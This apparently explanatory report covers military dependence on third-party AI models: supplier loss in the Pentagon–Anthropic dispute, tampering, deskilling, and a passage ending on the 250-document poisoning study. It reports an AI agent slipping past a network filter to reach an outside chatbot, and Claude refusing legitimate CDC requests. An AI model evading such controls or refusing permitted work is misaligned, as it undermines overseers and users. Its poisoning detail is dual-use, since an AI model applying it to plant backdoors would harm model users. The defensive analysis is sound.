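# Defence reliance on third-party AI models: supply-chain, tampering and cognitive dependence risks

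## How armed forces come to depend on AI models they did not build

Armed forces increasingly do their staff work with AI models that private companies trained, own and can change. A *third-party model* is an AI model that the defence organisation using it did not train and does not fully control. Most are *foundation models*, large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. Relying on a third-party model exposes an armed force to three risks. The supplier, or a company it relies on, may fail or pull out. Someone may tamper with the model. Its users may lose the skill and judgement they would need to work without it or to notice its errors.

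Much of the public evidence comes from the United States. Its Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, opened a chatbot portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025. Google's Gemini for Government was the first tool on the portal, as the department announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Elon Musk's Grok followed in August 2026.

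### From training data to a staff officer's screen

A logistics officer might ask ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, for a first draft of a resupply plan and get a reply in seconds. That reply depends on years of work by people the officer's service does not employ.

The developer starts by gathering text, images and computer code from the web, from licensed archives and from people it pays to write examples. It decides what to include, but strangers wrote most of the material and nobody has read it all. *Provenance* is the documented origin and history of a model and its data. The buyer of a foundation model gets at best a summary of its provenance.

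In pre-training, a program turns that data into *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The weights start out random. The program feeds in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that did come next. (It minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct fragment.) After trillions of repetitions, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and technique. The developer controls this step, usually using chips made by other companies, and the buyer sees none of it.

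Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples and ratings, so that the model answers questions, keeps to a tone and refuses certain requests. The supplier trains its policies into the model at this stage, and a large customer can bargain over them. OpenAI wrote in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the Pentagon would get a custom ChatGPT whose safeguards, in the model and in the platform, would support "all lawful uses". The customer can check the fine-tuned model's behaviour by typing requests and reading the answers.

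The developer picks a version to release, tests it and publishes as many of the results as it likes. Engineers may then make smaller copies by *quantization*, storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on smaller hardware. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, give the example of going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which may slightly reduce accuracy. A buyer who reads the full model's test results and then runs a smaller copy is relying on tests of a different model.

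A host then loads the weights onto servers and controls those servers, their logs and their connections. The tools on GenAI.mil are accredited at Impact Level 5, a security tier for cloud systems that handle controlled unclassified information (material that is not secret but that staff may not release freely). The accreditation covers how well the host protects data, not whether the model answers correctly.

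The buyer has most say over integration, the work of connecting the model to manuals, databases and other software. Gemini on GenAI.mil looks up documents before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation) and also draws on Google Search. The department presented both as protection against invented answers. Both also lengthen the supply chain, because an answer now depends on what those documents and web pages contain at the time. The department can see and restrict its own documents but has no such control over the web.

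A supplier can also change the system while it is in use, by swapping in a newer model, altering a filter or rewriting the standing instructions that precede every user's question. The logistics officer may see no difference on the screen. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) count update channels as part of the AI supply chain, alongside data, weights and cloud providers, in *SoK*, a study of AI in civil infrastructure such as power grids.

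In a survey for Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 14 of the 18 participants (78%) reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, an Oxford cyber-security centre, surveyed people from 13 organisations before a workshop that included defence specialists. The sample is so small that the result only hints at how common the problem is elsewhere.

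### Why a model differs from ordinary software

If targeting software rejects coordinates outside a boundary, a reviewer can find the line of code that contains the boundary. A reviewer cannot check a language model this way. The program that runs the model is fairly short and performs the same kinds of multiplication whatever the question. What the model has learned is stored in billions of weights, and a reviewer cannot go through them one by one and find a rule in each. Researchers have matched some patterns of activity inside models to recognisable concepts, but nobody can yet fully work out what a large model will do from its weights.

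Smith and Ingram recommend checksums (short fingerprints that a program computes from a file) and digital signatures for any model that comes from outside. These take little effort and are worth having, but they only establish that the file is the one the supplier sent. If a fault entered during training, the fingerprint will still match.

Buyers therefore fall back on *assurance*, which is evidence from testing and monitoring that a system does what its user needs and nothing harmful. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so it can miss a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, the *trigger*, is present. Smith and Ingram cite earlier research in which an image model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign carried a small yellow square. Tests without the square would have missed this backdoor.

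### Three forms of access

A buyer's exposure depends a good deal on where the model's weights are stored. With a supplier-run service, the weights stay on machines the supplier owns or rents, and the buyer sends questions over a network. A supplier's model can also run on a government network or in a government-accredited cloud, as on GenAI.mil. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight model*, so a buyer can keep one on its own computers with no connection to the developer.

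| Form of access | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-run service | The supplier, within the contract | The supplier; the buyer can only stop using it | Answers, and whatever documents the supplier hands over |
| Supplier's model on a government network | The supplier makes new versions; contract and technical set-up decide who installs them | Whoever runs the network; also the supplier, if it runs the servers or controls the licence | Answers and, if the contract allows, logs; usually not the weights |
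| Open weights that the buyer runs | The buyer | The buyer | The weights and all activity on its own machines; usually not the full training data |

The government-hosted form is the hardest to define. OpenAI wrote that its model on GenAI.mil runs in authorised government cloud infrastructure and that the data stay there and do not train its public models. That partly settles who can read the logistics officer's question, but OpenAI did not state who can replace or disable the model, or whether anyone in government may examine its weights. A classified network has fewer outside connections, but the supplier still has to agree to provide its model there. Business Standard reported in *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* that OpenAI accepted classified work after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, collapsed over the terms of military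 use.

Open weights remove that worry, since a developer cannot recall a copy stored on someone else's disk. But the buyer takes over work the supplier would otherwise do, such as securing the servers, testing the model and replacing it when it falls behind. The download may also be malicious. Smith and Ingram describe more than 100 malicious models that turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public repository, in files that could run an attacker's code when a user loaded them. More turned up there in early 2025. An open-weight model is also still a third-party model, and the buyer knows little about how it was made despite controlling the file.

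### GenAI.mil and the scale of use

James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, recalled at a conference on 22 September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, some of them through "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). By the time of the conference, he said, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. The Department of War reported in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that the portal had passed one million users after two months.

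Almost immediately, Graham (2026) reported a larger figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributing it to a top department official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the portal, so either the total had jumped or the two officials were counting different things. The 1.7 million figure is safer because the Department of War itself published it, on 31 August, as a count of unique users.

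The replacement of GAMECHANGER, the department's older AI-supported tool for searching its own policies, is better evidence of dependence than someone having tried a chatbot once. In 2026 the CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, decided to move that search onto GenAI.mil, where it said more people would find it. It set the old application's retirement for 26 June, when users would get a beta version of the replacement, with full capability to follow later in the summer. After a change like that, the portal is no longer an optional extra, because users have no separate application to go back to. Mazol also said that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

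*Lock-in* is dependence on one supplier because replacing it would take too much time or money, or lose too much capability. When the department added Grok, it claimed to be "eliminating vendor lock". The claim is fair for light work, since a user who wants a memo summarised can switch chatbots in a minute, but doubtful for anything heavier. Work on a version of ChatGPT suitable for controlled information began in February, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), and the product launched on 31 August, so adding a willing supplier took more than six months. Users also build things inside each product. The department advertised Grok's persistent projects and its reusable "playbooks" for institutional knowledge, but did not say whether a unit could move them to a competitor's product.

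Having several suppliers also gives less protection if they fail together. The Air Force's Personnel Center wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion", but those opinions are only as independent as the models behind them. A *common-mode failure* is one fault that disables or corrupts several systems at once because they share a component. Three chatbots could share a cloud provider, some of the same web pages in their training data, or a faulty document that an officer has uploaded to each of them.

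### The three risks defined

*Supply-chain failure* means that the model, or something it needs to run, becomes unavailable or can no longer be used on terms the buyer can accept. For example, a brigade that plans its fuel convoys with a hosted model could be left without an alternative if the supplier ends the service mid-deployment over a contract dispute. A bankruptcy or data-centre outage would leave the planners in the same position.

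*Tampering* is any unauthorised change to a model, its data or its software, before or after delivery. One form is *data poisoning*, planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A foreign intelligence service might add doctored photographs to a public image collection so that a vehicle-recognition model trained on it labels any tank with a certain painted mark as a lorry. An intruder could also attack the servers that host a model. According to IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked*, Reuters reported in November 2026 that Cloud One, an Air Force platform that hosts military applications, had been breached. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the breach, and the article gives no sign that anyone altered an AI model.

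*Cognitive dependence* means that users can no longer do a task well, or check it, without the tool. Two processes contribute to it. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and *deskilling* is losing an ability because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. For example, an intelligence section that has worked from AI summaries for two years might be unable to write the morning brief in time when the network goes down. The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is correct or more reliable than the alternative.

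Dependence on AI models may begin with habits that look harmless and often are. MeriTalk reported in *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that Army recruiters can now ask a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star which waiver an applicant needs, instead of searching manuals or asking a senior colleague. The Army says this saves time and does not mention any loss of skill, but asking senior colleagues is one of the ways junior recruiters learn the job.

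The three risks also differ in who causes the harm. An attacker acts in secret, usually against the wishes of both the supplier and the buyer. A supplier that withdraws a model or changes its rules usually acts lawfully and openly, and any remedy the buyer has is in the contract. Users lose skills gradually, without anyone deciding that they should. The three can look alike to a commander. For example, if more and more errors turn up in a unit's readiness reports, which a model drafts and an officer corrects, an intruder may have altered the model, the supplier may have installed a cheaper version, or the officer may have stopped correcting drafts that are no worse than before. Comparing the model file with the original can expose an intruder's change, and the supplier's records should show a new version. To find out whether the officer is the cause, someone has to test them without the tool.

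## The Anthropic dispute and the loss of a supplier

In 2026 the Pentagon cut itself off from Anthropic, whose AI model, Claude, it was using in military operations, because the two sides could not agree on what the military could use Claude for. Anthropic had not gone bankrupt, and Claude still worked. The lawsuits that followed made public emails, memos and technical declarations that show in unusual detail how a military loses an AI supplier.

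### From contract to ban

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a federal appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 it also used Anthropic's partners' platforms to access Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into work across the department. Judge Rita Lin recorded most of this history as undisputed fact in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

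Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would kill without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand general policy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft language by email with Emil Michael,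 the under secretary for research and engineering.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs. Designating Anthropic a risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, which is hard to reconcile with forcing the company to supply it as essential to defence. At the same meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

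Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. Two days later, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

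### Two laws, two results

Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. One was under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect the Pentagon's national security systems. The other was under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in different courts.

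| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is malice necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority of the D.C. Circuit panel |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Injunction against the designation, 26 March 2026 | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April 2026 |
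| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The early rulings differed partly because the judges weighed the interests differently. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit judges accepted that Anthropic was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case ran. But they weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

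In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, which excluded an open dispute over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps required by Congress and the department's own regulations. He never explained which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment, which should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

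Lin's remedy protects Anthropic from the § 3252 designation and the actions tied to it, but does not restore Pentagon users' access to Claude. Her March injunction expressly left the department free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means, and in August she repeated that it may choose any vendor. Units that relied on a supplier's model may therefore have to replace it even if the supplier wins in court.

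On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right about the FASCSA designation, which still stood because Lin had no power over it in her case, although his statement sounded like defiance of the court.

Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in a majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that Hegseth's judgement only had to be reasonable, and that he had grounds for it because Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to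 fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, whether or not its developer meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA requires malicious intent just as § 3252 does.

The majority also held that the department's failure to follow FASCSA's advance-notice procedures was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It found no link between Anthropic's public advocacy and the designation, which it attributed to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Lin had inferred retaliation from much the same record. The two courts disagree directly about why the government acted, but less about the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reading of § 3252 without rejecting it.

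Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the panel had stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to cover practically every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

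Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal against the August judgment in California. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September ruling, mentions the permanent injunction in the California case but no further action there. The government's earlier appeal against the March injunction has been on hold, at both sides' request, to await the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

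### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In his four-page case for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt the government had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be running a black box with possible hidden biases or backdoors.

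Two Anthropic executives described the arrangement to the court differently. They said Anthropic gives a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors. The department and outside cloud providers then test it with prompts that resemble the intended work and decide whether to install it. After that the model does not change. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To make any change, it has to train a complete replacement, which must pass the same tests before the department accepts it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block an answer. The ban on surveillance and autonomous killing was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

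The government produced no evidence against this account. Its lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model. Judge Lin answered that the department tests each version and controls whether to install it. The government had not responded to Anthropic's evidence that the tests would catch a planted fault.

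That was enough to decide a lawsuit, but the engineering question is harder because testers can miss a backdoor if they never try its trigger. Michael was right that a buyer cannot fully inspect a new model, but this is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The department therefore has as much reason to worry about a poisoned update to the models it bought to replace Claude.

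Refusals are a more practical concern, and they need no remote access. Before delivering a model, a developer trains it to decline certain requests, and it may then decline a legitimate one. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or even negligence. The D.C. Circuit majority still counted such refusals against the company. It makes little difference to an officer with ten minutes to finish a plan whether the model refuses because of its training or has been switched off. Testing on realistic requests before an operation should expose many of these refusals, though probably not all.

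### Is a restriction a form of sabotage?

The Pentagon has a stronger argument about availability than about sabotage. Commanders need to know before an operation whether they can use a tool for any lawful order. If a contract forbids "mass surveillance", somebody has to decide whether a particular search of phone records counts, and in wartime there may be no time to argue. Michael said in a declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, it would be awkward to plan around a policy if the supplier grants exceptions case by case.

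Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical tool keeps control over its lawful uses. Trump and Hegseth added that such decisions belong to the president, whom voters elect to command the armed forces, rather than to Anthropic's unelected executives.

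Amodei replied in writing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was never written to address, which would make "lawful" a weak limit. He acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A manufacturer's warning that its equipment is unsafe for some purpose is useful to the buyer, even if the buyer would rather judge for itself.

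Lin added that the government had not behaved as if it feared a saboteur. The limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and approved Anthropic for top-secret work. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the company was offering for cyber defence, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it. The D.C. Circuit majority considered these continued dealings limited and was not persuaded by them. It also excused the lack of advance process on grounds of urgency, because war with Iran broke out within days of the dispute.

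On the evidence, the Pentagon had a good reason to look for another supplier but a poor one for calling Anthropic a saboteur. A buyer can plan for a limit that a supplier announces in advance, by choosing other tools for the forbidden tasks or by not depending on that supplier at all. Countering sabotage calls for secrecy, inspection and sometimes sudden exclusion. The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA allows the government to use a tool designed for sabotage against a supplier's announced limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk too. As a result, suppliers may keep quiet about their models' weaknesses, which would leave military buyers knowing less.

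### Why Claude was hard to replace

News organisations reported that Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets, and that US forces used it in the campaign against Iran. The court papers are less specific but consistent with these reports. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of its technology "in our warfighting systems" during active military operations, under a contract with one of the department's main contractors. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised the question with a software vendor. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to this use of its technology.

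The speed at which agencies withdrew Claude roughly indicates how much they relied on it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it did not yet have a full list of either. The Department of War gave its components up to 180 days. Trump's order had allowed the department this extra time, so the longer deadline reflects politics as well as engineering. Still, the department was willing to keep using a supplier it called hostile, and Hegseth had announced that Anthropic would continue to provide its services during the transition. The simplest explanation is that the department did not expect to manage without Claude much sooner.

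Suppose an intelligence section has Claude turn field reports into a table, which another program then plots on a map. Someone in the section has spent weeks adjusting the prompt, the written instructions to the model, until the tables come out right. Given the same prompt, a different model might, for example, leave out an uncertain location that Claude would have marked with a question mark, which would make the map look more certain than it should. After switching models, the section has to rewrite the prompt and check the results against old reports.

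The programs around the model also have to be changed. A contractor wrote the code that sends the reports to Claude and reads the table that comes back, and if Claude is part of a product the contractor sells to several units, all of them have to wait for a new version. Testing then starts again, because Claude's test scores don't measure how often its replacement misreads a grid reference.

Security approval can take longer than the engineering. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, and Claude needed separate approval for cloud systems that hold controlled unclassified information. According to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, Michael said in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that getting a model into classified systems takes far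 more than putting software on a public cloud. He was defending a change of policy, but his remarks also show how few alternatives the department had in February.

The least visible drawback of switching models is its effect on analysts' habits. After a year with one model, analysts know where it tends to go wrong, such as confusing two villages with similar names. They check those parts of its output and skim the rest. A new model makes different mistakes, so analysts may check the wrong lines, and for the first few months they could miss more errors even if the new model is more accurate overall.

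When a unit loses its supplier, it goes without service for the time needed to bring in a replacement, minus the notice it received. With six months' notice, a replacement that takes nine months leaves a three-month gap. If the new supplier had to go through the same 18-month vetting as Anthropic, the gap would be a year, unless the vetting had started before the dispute. Buyers can shorten the gap by keeping a second supplier approved, saving their test questions and writing software that does not depend on a particular model. Each of these measures costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

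Contractors faced the problem as well. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members had seen terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray", and that some would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The associations supported Anthropic, so they had a reason to stress the damage. In a simpler case, one Anthropic partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract from Claude to a competing model, which shows that replacement is possible for some civilian work. The court papers do not describe that contract in enough detail to compare it with a targeting system.

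Some contractors may not know that they depend on Claude. A small firm, for example, could be using a document-search tool without knowing which model its vendor chose. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies whose contracts contain FASCSA clauses that they may have to find and report every direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products in their government work, and stop, if the Pentagon tells them to. The department's deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activities was 30 September, according to Mondaq, roughly a month after the original 180 days ran out.

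### More suppliers and the faults they share

"Never again will we be single-threaded with any one model," Michael promised in May. That month the Pentagon made agreements with eight firms (accounts differ on the number) to put their AI on its classified networks. This is a sensible answer to a dispute like Anthropic's, because if one company withdraws or the government drops it, others are already under contract.

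An agreement with another supplier helps only once that supplier's model is working. Someone has to install the model on the right network, connect it to the same data, test it on the same tasks and let staff practise with it. In late September, James Mazol said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which suggests that some of this work was still to be done. With eight signed contracts but only one working integration, a unit would be about as dependent on a single supplier as it was in February.

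The protection also depends on the suppliers failing separately. Say that each of three suppliers is unavailable on 5% of days and that their outages have nothing to do with one another. All three are then down together on 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of days, or about one day in 8,000. Now add a shared cause, such as a failure at a cloud provider that hosts all three, which stops every one of them on 1% of days. In general, if *c* is the chance of the shared failure, *p* the chance that a single supplier fails for its own reasons and *n* the number of suppliers, the chance of losing them all is:

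*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

With these invented figures, the result is a little over 1%, or about one day in 99. Using four suppliers, or even eight, would hardly change it, because the total can never fall below *c*. To reduce it further, the Pentagon would have to deal with the shared cause, for example by using separate cloud providers.

A false claim that several models learned from the same training data is harder to notice than an outage, and an officer who consults more of those models could become more confident in the mistake.

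Suppliers may also withdraw for related reasons. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Their employers had not taken Anthropic's position, and the brief does not mean they will. But a scandal over surveillance or an autonomous weapon could put the same pressure on several companies at once. The government's conduct could also reduce the number of suppliers. A source in the contracting industry told Nextgov/FCW in April that contractors feared losing work over their past decisions or public stances, however well they did the job.

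### When a supplier stops for safety reasons

OpenAI, which took on classified work after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, had a different kind of interruption in September 2026. On 20 September, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) got past a network filter during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a wider pause in training its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

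The pause covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use", which means running an already trained model and letting it search, execute code or operate other software. Much of the press described the announcement as a halt to training, which would delay future models but leave existing ones available. A pause in tool use could also affect people who already rely on a model to do more than write text.

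It is unclear whether any government user lost a service. A version of ChatGPT that the Pentagon has already installed can keep running even if OpenAI stops training its successor, and a staff officer who uses it to edit memos would probably notice nothing. A unit that had built a process around an agent running on OpenAI's newest model would be more exposed to disruption.

An "any lawful use" clause gives a buyer little protection against this kind of interruption. It defines what the buyer may do with a model, but does not by itself oblige the supplier to keep running a model it believes is unsafe. A buyer could negotiate for advance warning and the right to keep using the version it has already tested. But if the supplier stopped because of a fault in that version, the buyer would have to choose between losing the tool and keeping one that its maker no longer trusts.

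## Poisoned training data and the 250-document experiment

In court, the Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. A stranger could also try to poison it without Anthropic's knowledge, by publishing text on the web that ends up in the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. An experiment from October 2025 suggests that a few hundred documents may be enough.

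### What the researchers did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich.

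At every size, the researchers trained models on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a ratio earlier research had recommended as the best use of a given amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, about 22 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times.

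All the poisoned documents taught the model the same harmless behaviour: producing gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers could measure this during pre-training, before any chatbot training. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger phrase, and compared the *perplexity* of the text it wrote next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each token. Pre-training minimises this same average. A perplexity of 10 means the text is about as predictable as tokens picked at random from ten equally likely options. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

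The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250. By the end of training, those 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 when the trigger was present, while text without the trigger stayed normal. The charts in Anthropic's account of the study show a rise of about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly overlapped. Models usually began producing gibberish abruptly, after training on somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they had also trained on.

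For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (about 1,680 per document). They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, a share 22 times as large, but had less effect on it.

### Why a fixed number is worse for the defender

Earlier experiments had often poisoned 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. Collecting more text would make an attacker's work harder if poisoning required a fixed percentage of the data, but not if it requires a fixed number of documents, and it also gives attackers more places to publish. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 24 million. Nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would still work at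 that scale.

Spot checks are close to useless against so few poisoned documents. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's dataset contains about 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have roughly a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Developers therefore depend on automatic filters. Even an imperfect filter is useful, mainly because it raises the number of documents an attacker has to plant. If a filter removes a share *r* of the poisoned documents, the attacker must plant 250 / (1 − *r*) for 250 to get through. That is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%.

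One likely reason clean data fails to dilute the poison is that the trigger rarely occurs in it, so the model reads almost nothing that contradicts the hidden rule. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution. However, extra clean data does help against general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the loss of quality on clean text to the poisoned share of the data, ε, by an approximate power law, *C* × ε^*a*.

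The researchers checked their result in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a different behaviour: switching from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success in runs trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

### What later training does to a backdoor

A backdoor planted in pre-training reaches a military user only if it survives fine-tuning and any other later training. When Souly and colleagues kept training the Pythia model on clean text, the German backdoor weakened only slowly.

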